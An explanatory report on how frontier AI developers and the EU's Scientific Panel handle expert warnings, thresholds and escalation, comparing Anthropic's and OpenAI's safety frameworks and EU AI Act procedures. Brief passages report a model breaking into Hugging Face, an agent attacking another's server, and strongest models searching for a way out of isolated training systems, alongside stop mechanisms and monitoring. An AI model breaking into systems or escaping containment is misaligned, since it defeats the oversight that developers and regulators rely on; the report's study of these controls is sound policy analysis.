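# External expert warnings and internal escalation at frontier AI developers

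## What outside warnings and internal escalation are

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and mostly decide for themselves what to do about the results. People outside these companies increasingly assess the models too, and they issue an outside warning when they conclude that a danger may be near. Escalation means passing a safety concern, under a stated rule, to people with more authority. An outside warning has little effect on a model until someone who can restrict that model acts on it, by choice or on a regulator's orders.

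### The basic terms

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards each level of danger requires and who decides. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is one such framework and contains clear examples of most of the other terms.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a framework requires a decision or a safeguard. An AI system reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections, including filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

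Early warning thresholds are set below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, uses the phrase for Anthropic's threshold on automated research, which a company can reach when AI appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold marks when to start preparing.

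An escalation trigger is the event or finding that makes escalation mandatory. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. If the company finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board of directors. Otherwise the board learns of the report in a quarterly update.

A decision right is the authority to make a particular decision, such as stopping a training run or approving a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow, and then inform the board. A trigger can exist without a decision right. For example, a rule may require a company to tell its board about a problem without giving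 the board any say over the training run that caused it.

### Where the frameworks came from

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's published version history. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three rested on "if-then commitments", under which the company applies a certain safeguard if a model gains a certain ability.

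Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that these documents had to be rough. He compared them to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company puts into use to find and fix its faults. Nuclear regulators can estimate the odds of damage to a reactor core because they know which accident they fear, whereas nobody had a case of AI-assisted weapons production to study. Karnofsky thought that mature risk management might take decades, and he preferred that companies make vague commitments and revise them often rather than wait for rigorous ones that would arrive too late.

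Safety frameworks became an international expectation on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish one if they had not done so already. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would state when a severe risk became "intolerable" unless mitigated, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised accountable governance structures. They would set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Governments had made less progress than the companies. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27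 countries agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promises and said that regulation would have to accompany them. In an open letter of 4 June 2024, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote that the companies held a great deal of non-public information about risk, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked for an anonymous process through which staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The request to include an independent organisation is an early version of a formal route between a developer and an outside expert body, though the information would have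 gone from the developer to the outside body.

The Seoul wording was in one respect firmer than what some companies now promise. Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

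### Three kinds of outside expert body

An outside expert body is a panel, evaluator or auditor that judges the risks of a developer's models or practices but is not employed by that developer. Its effectiveness depends largely on what it has access to and whom it addresses.

Among outside experts, panels that summarise the science know the least about any single company. At the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, 27 countries chose Bengio to lead a report on the state of research into AI's capabilities and risks, and the United Nations has since created its own scientific panel. These panels work mainly from published research and write for governments in general. They can establish that a type of danger is growing, but they are badly placed to find out that a particular company's unreleased model recently crossed one of that company's thresholds.

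Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's Scientific Panel may send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. What the developer then has to do depends on what the AI Office does next.

Evaluators and auditors examine one company, often at its invitation, and get much closer to the evidence. METR's investigation of Anthropic in 2026 took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from what METR published.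 It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

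About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside audit of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The audit does not focus on whether the results were safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants closer scrutiny. His proposals for legislation, summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, include embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Regulators would have the power to block a release or a training run.

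### The five steps from evidence to action

A formal warning is a reasoned, recorded statement by an outside expert body that a model may have crossed a threshold or that a serious risk exists. It takes effect in five steps:

1. Someone gathers evidence.
2. Experts judge the evidence.
3. The warning reaches a named person.
4. Someone with authority decides.
5. Staff carry out a measure.

Halden, a hypothetical developer, plans to release a model in six weeks. Its framework contains a weapons threshold like Anthropic's. Halden invites an outside evaluator to run a trial in which sixty biology graduates attempt harmless tasks that stand in for the hard parts of making a weapon. Half use the model and half use an ordinary search engine. The graduates with the model do far better.

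That evidence might never have existed. Halden could have withheld access until after the release, or supplied a version of the model with its filters switched on, so that the trial measured the filters. Testers acting in good faith can also miss an ability. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, although it thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. If Halden's trial had had the same fault, the two groups might have scored alike, leaving nobody with grounds for a warning.

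Three specialists now read the results. Sixty people is a small sample, and one of the three suspects that the model's advantage would vanish in a real laboratory. They could ask for a larger trial and miss the release date, or settle their disagreement by softening the text until it no longer mentions the threshold. Better access to evidence does not remove the uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about it. Halden's specialists eventually write that the model has plausibly crossed the threshold. Whether "plausibly" is enough depends on Halden's framework. If the framework requires action only once the company has "determined" that the model crossed the threshold, the company can do nothing even if everyone agrees with the specialists.

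Someone then has to receive the warning. If Halden's framework names its head of safety as the recipient, she has the document that afternoon. If it names nobody, the document goes to the manager who arranged the trial, who may not know that it is urgent or may not want to be the person who delays a launch. A warning can also reach the right person too late. Anthropic's executives consider any outside feedback available when they approve a Risk Report, the document in which the company periodically argues how large the risks from its models are. In a formal external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. An objection can therefore arrive more than a month after the executives have decided. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the review before the board considers the report, and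 may later require this.

Only Halden's chief executive can postpone the release; the head of safety cannot. The chief executive might spend two weeks working out whether the decision is his or the board's. He might also accept the warning and release the model anyway, reasoning that a competitor will soon offer something just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows for an argument of that type, provided that the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, explicitly approve any Risk Report in which it plays a major role. A chief executive who reads a warning and rejects it for stated reasons may be making a terrible mistake, but someone with authority has at least considered the warning and made a decision. If that never happens, a better argument from the specialists would have made no difference.

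A decision to postpone a release and limit the model to one small team can fail if staff cancel the launch but overlook the copies already running in other research groups. OpenAI faced a version of this problem. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company's research jobs are decentralised and change often, which made them a poor place for a critical safety control. OpenAI instead put its stop mechanism in the layer that handles every request to a model. In other cases, the developer has not yet worked out what the measure should be. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold and was still "evaluating the implications".

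A warning must get through all five steps, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a warning would get through all five about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Perfecting just one step would raise that only to about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

### Warnings, alarms and the timing problem

Experts want evidence before they warn, but staff must contain an incident before they know what caused it. Evidence tends to come late. Karnofsky pointed out that well-grounded answers about some dangers may be impossible to get until systems that clearly pose them exist. Zinner similarly notes that by the time faster research progress shows up in benchmark scores, the work behind it is already done. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Four days after that, OpenAI announced a system, described in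 its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The two tasks are different, so the comparison does not show that METR was slow. But a developer cannot wait weeks for an evaluator's report during an incident, and an evaluator given only 35 seconds would have to guess.

A warning concerns a risk that changes over weeks or months, such as a new generation of models becoming more useful to weapon-makers, whereas an alarm concerns an event in progress, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system. Alarms belong to incident response, the work of detecting, containing, investigating and reporting such events.

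Control Room handles alarms. Each research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before it produces more output. When a monitoring system flags a job that should stop, it sends a termination request with that number, and Control Room then refuses the job's further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds, a delay Raj attributes to a cache that temporarily stores earlier authorisations to help the system cope with the volume of requests. No panel or executive has to approve the stop, because OpenAI gave the system that authority beforehand. OpenAI could do so because a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time and frustrates a researcher. An interim measure is a reversible restriction that staff apply while they are still gathering evidence.

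Warnings usually call for more disruptive action. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and safeguards. Mathur reported that Amodei said the decision was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. A developer would want a reasoned case before accepting a delay that long, and a single automated signal could hardly provide one.

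The same people may have to deal with both outside warnings and internal escalation. For example, an evaluator in the fifth week of an 11-week study may find in a log that a model is attacking somebody else's server. Her report is due in six weeks, but that day she needs the phone number of someone who can stop the job. Repeated internal alarms are also evidence for a later outside warning, and a warning can persuade a developer to set its alarms to go off sooner.

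## Who decides inside a developer that a threshold has been crossed

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Company specialists gather evidence and recommend a course of action, and the board either oversees the decision or hears about it afterwards. Outsiders can contribute evidence and criticism, but neither company has promised to follow their advice.

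Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by August 2025, and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. OpenAI still uses the second version of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that the document, written mostly in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

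### Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. They ask colleagues, and usually outside experts, to look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination".

The company also judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Test scores alone do not decide the question. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be needlessly cautious, and its staff instead had to argue that a model was still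 well short of each threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The two executives can stop a training run or a release by refusing to approve it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The rules for internal use are looser. Anthropic can start using a new model internally before publishing its analysis, which it must do within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than its predecessors. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

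After the two executives approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal comments. They must approve the report themselves only if it relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The policy requires that outside comments go to the two executives, but not to the board or the Trust. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy even if the board never saw an outside expert's objection to a draft.

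As another check, at least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and can complain if the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing quickly and some of the relevant information was highly sensitive.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that unconditional commitment with narrower ones.

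Anthropic's reason was that the total danger from AI depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused to build better safeguards while its competitors carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

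The new promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past its automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. But if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, it has not promised to delay, and says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. The public might most want a developer to stop during such a race, though if Anthropic's reasoning is right, stopping alone would also achieve least then.

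These promises began to apply in November 2026, when Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Whether it must now delay depends on what it knows about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which scenario it is in.

The main objection to this approach predates version 3.0. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues warned that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken standards together. Each company would relax a little because the others had, until the whole industry reached a level of risk that nobody had judged to be safe. Stelling and colleagues also thought that a framework should commit a company to pausing if it cannot put the necessary controls in place.

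Much of this disagreement depends on how competitors respond when one company pauses. Anthropic assumes that they continue. If a pause instead put pressure on them to follow, the old promise was more valuable than Anthropic allows. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives Anthropic some support. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and later said that this had hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. However, OpenAI has an interest in describing its pause as harmful to its position, and one company's account cannot show what effect a firm, public and long-standing promise would have had.

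Version 3.0 and its revisions added some safeguards against abuse of the competitor argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to existing risk. It must also publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and protections when it relies on them to justify going ahead. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, because outsiders cannot accuse the company of breaking its word if it chooses not to.

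### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

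OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and decides in advance what score suggests that the model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, which might involve laboratory work or outside evaluators.

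If the model has crossed the threshold, the Safety Advisory Group next assesses whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can "approve or reject". The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The group can therefore declare a model dangerous but cannot hold it back. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. That instruction is sensible in routine cases, but in a close case it pushes the group towards adding a safeguard rather than recommending a halt.

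OpenAI's rule on halting development is much firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls when the halt can end.

The first real test came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might be Critical for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. Given the right tools, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. It appears instead to have designated Astra as Critical under the old framework and described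 the safeguards for Critical models in the announcement. That may have satisfied the rule on halting, but an outside expert who had read only the framework could not have known which safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This last requirement makes OpenAI's conditions stricter than Anthropic's in one useful respect, because OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards to the other developer's level.

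A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published on 28 May 2026 and covers legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote when introducing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with outside experts as one of several sources for risk assessments, alongside model tests, market analyses and investigations of serious incidents.

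### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for large training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

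Replacing a threshold rule with a safety-case rule would shift the burden of proof. A threshold rule lets training continue until someone establishes that the model has become too dangerous, while a safety-case rule stops training until someone makes a good enough argument for continuing. Ambiguous evidence would therefore hold up a training run instead of letting it continue.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case usually argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For example, a team that wants to resume a run might argue that its model cannot reach the internet. OpenAI already collects evidence on this point. It cuts its training systems off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out, according to its *Managing frontier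 AI risk* (2026). If a model escaped, the team would have to repair the system or find another argument before resuming the run.

Safety cases would also make outside criticism easier to use. A company can easily put off an expert's general warning that its model seems dangerous by promising to look into it. With a safety case, the expert could instead show that a specific claim is false, which would remove one of the company's stated grounds for continuing.

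OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, since each new level of AI ability brings unforeseen complexity. Even so, it reported on 18 November that it had introduced them. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before its public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but that wording does not require this review, which is the most important step. A safety case that the training team writes and its own managers accept would provide little assurance.

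OpenAI wants a similar rule for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, InfoCom reported on 1 December. They did not specify who would enforce this. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. An outside body could therefore hardly warn that a company had passed one of these levels.

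### Google DeepMind

Google calls its dangerous levels "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025, Google reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Google thought a revision in the following months might reach the critical level, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began to put a response plan in place. Who at Google decides that a threshold has been crossed, and who could stop a training run because of it, is unconfirmed for the framework in force in December 2026.

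### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the framework.

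Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. This is perhaps the most useful number in the study, because it means a typical company could triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made, whereas a low score against nuclear standards might only show that AI is a young industry.

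Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20 per cent, and the 75 per cent that the best existing practices would earn together. On the points most relevant to escalation, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and they found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied to steps as serious as pausing development. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. An outside expert with an urgent finding would struggle to work out from most of these documents whom to contact.

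Anthropic has since replaced the text that scored 34 per cent. The new version removes the unconditional promise to pause and adds Risk Reports and outside review, so it could score higher or lower. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 framework, but it has introduced safety cases without revising that document, so scoring the document again would not count them.

A score is also weak evidence of what a company does. The researchers caution that they checked whether commitments were present, without judging their quality, and that practice may differ from what companies write down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, but the text of its framework would be the same in either case.

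A company can also have a good rule but misjudge the model it applies to. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If a company believes a model is harmless, it may never apply its rules for dangerous models. This is one of the better arguments for letting someone outside the company judge the model too.

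### What an outside warning can set in motion

Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor the main body of version 2 of OpenAI's framework makes an outside warning a trigger for escalation. A warning can still have some effect, depending on when it arrives and what it is about.

Suppose the specialists who examined Halden's model had found the same problem in one of Anthropic's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would receive their letter along with the draft Risk Report if it arrived while they were considering the report. If it arrived a week after they had approved the report, no clause would require them to reopen the decision, and the next report might be six months away. In that case, the specialists might do better to write to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to require an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic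 needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

Anthropic must also commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions meet this standard. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met the threshold makes such a review much more likely. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish disagreements, recommendations and complaints about how Anthropic treated them, provided they protect confidential information. Anthropic does not have to reply to what they publish or act on it.

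At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion", and any opinion it gets becomes part of the evidence it considers. The company will also work with outside evaluators if it thinks a release deserves deeper testing and they are "available and feasible" to use. Experts it has not consulted have one limited way to intervene. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review the safeguards, so an outsider who had broken through a filter could prompt a review if OpenAI accepted the evidence. The group would have discretion over how to treat a warning that the model itself was more capable than OpenAI believed.

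Sympathetic employees can only partly fill this gap. Both companies let staff report breaches of the framework, and an employee could use that channel to pass on an outsider's concern. But a model can be dangerous even when everyone has followed the procedure, and then the employee has no breach to report.

Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. Makers of food and medicines cannot be the sole judges of their own products, and the researchers see less and less reason to exempt AI. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds and to warn companies as models approach them. This would address the problem of "if we determine", because a company could no longer avoid a duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The proposal would still need a rule about what the company must do next, which neither company has yet written.

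The decision rights at the two companies are as follows.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Internal specialists | Internal staff, with deeper studies if the Safety Advisory Group asks |
| Who declares a threshold crossed? | The company ("if we determine"), in a report that the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | The Safety Advisory Group |
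| Who can stop training, internal use or release? | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the group's advice |
| Who else must approve, or can overrule? | The board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Leadership can reject the group's advice; a board committee "provides oversight" |
| What does the board see? | The decision, the Risk Report and internal comments, after approval | Leadership's decisions, through its Safety and Security Committee |
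| Must the company seek outside findings? | Only for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold, or if the Trust asks | Only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted and finds it feasible |
| Must it consider them? | Yes, if they are available when the executives decide | Yes, if the group requested them |
| Must it answer them? | No | No |
| Must it obey them? | No | No |

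## How government-appointed expert panels issue warnings

In the European Union, a panel of scientists can send warnings to a regulator with legal power over Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has promised to act on outside warnings. The regulator must consider each warning within a fixed time but may then decide to do nothing. Two other panels, one at the United Nations and one that writes the International AI Safety Report, advise governments but have no regulator to act on their warnings.

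### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most are academics, and all serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as the members' nominee for chair. Bengio is a member, as are Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research.

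The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's procedures. Members may not work for an AI provider (the Act's term for a company that supplies a model or system) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three members if it has suitable applicants.

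Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, objected to these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He complained that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of generalists, and wanted specialists with direct experience of uncovering what these models can do. The final list includes several such specialists. By nationality, 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths requirement, one more than the minimum, so the Commission had almost no room for more experts from Britain, Canada or the United States.

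The panel also started late. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

### How the panel issues a qualified alert

Members can start preparing a qualified alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. They would do so unpaid, since the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

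*Article 90* of the AI Act allows the panel to issue an alert on either of two grounds. The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The second ground matters mainly for models that have not been designated. For the best-known frontier models, the panel would use the first ground.

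"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. Three specialists who disagreed about Halden's sixty-person weapons trial could still agree that it gave reason to suspect a danger. The requirement that the risk be concrete and identifiable is probably harder to meet. A general worry that AI models are getting better at biology would not meet it, but a trial in which one model helped novices might.

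If the panel needs documents from a developer, it must ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, because it cannot demand them itself. At least 20 of the 60 members must authorise the request. A rapporteur, the member responsible for the task, must show that the work is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the work needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. Because the Commission appoints rapporteurs, members who begin an alert on their own initiative may need its cooperation before they can see confidential evidence. Members can also gather evidence at public hearings with outside experts or companies, which the chair may arrange if three members ask.

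An alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons, and it may include anything else members consider relevant. At least 31 of the 60 members must support it. Only the rapporteur and two colleagues may see confidential information that the Commission obtained from the developer, so up to 28 of the 31 supporters could be relying on a description of evidence they have not seen.

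Because the rule requires a majority of all members, an absence normally has the same effect as a no vote. However, the panel's own rules must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. This procedure would make it easier to issue an alert quickly, but the result would be less informative because 31 members who did not object may not have read the draft.

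### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The two weeks begin once the alert is complete, and the alert no longer counts as complete if the AI Office asks for more information. A cautious official could therefore postpone the deadline by repeatedly asking reasonable questions.

If the AI Office decides to take no measures, it must close the alert, but the European Commission's regulation does not require it to explain why. This is odd, because the same regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information. If the panel learned only that its alert was closed, it could not tell whether the AI Office had found an error in the evidence, thought the risk acceptable or wanted to avoid a dispute with the company.

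The AI Office can also respond with increasingly demanding measures. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act specifically mentions a qualified alert as a reason for such an investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and may demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. In Halden's case, government-appointed evaluators could repeat the weapons trial on a version of the model without filters.

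Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. These measures are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

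Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must state the grounds for its decision and tell the provider how to challenge it. Normally it must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

| Stage | What the Commission or its AI Office must do | What it may do |
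|---|---|---|
| Receiving an alert | Decide within two weeks of having a complete alert | Ask the panel for more information, which postpones the deadline |
| Taking no action | Close the alert | Keep its reasons to itself |
| Beginning to act | Inform the AI Board, which represents the member states | Hold a structured dialogue with the provider |
| Article 91 | State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines | Request documents and information |
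| Article 92 | Consult the AI Board | Evaluate the model, appoint experts and demand access |
| Article 93 | Respect the provider's rights under Article 94 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

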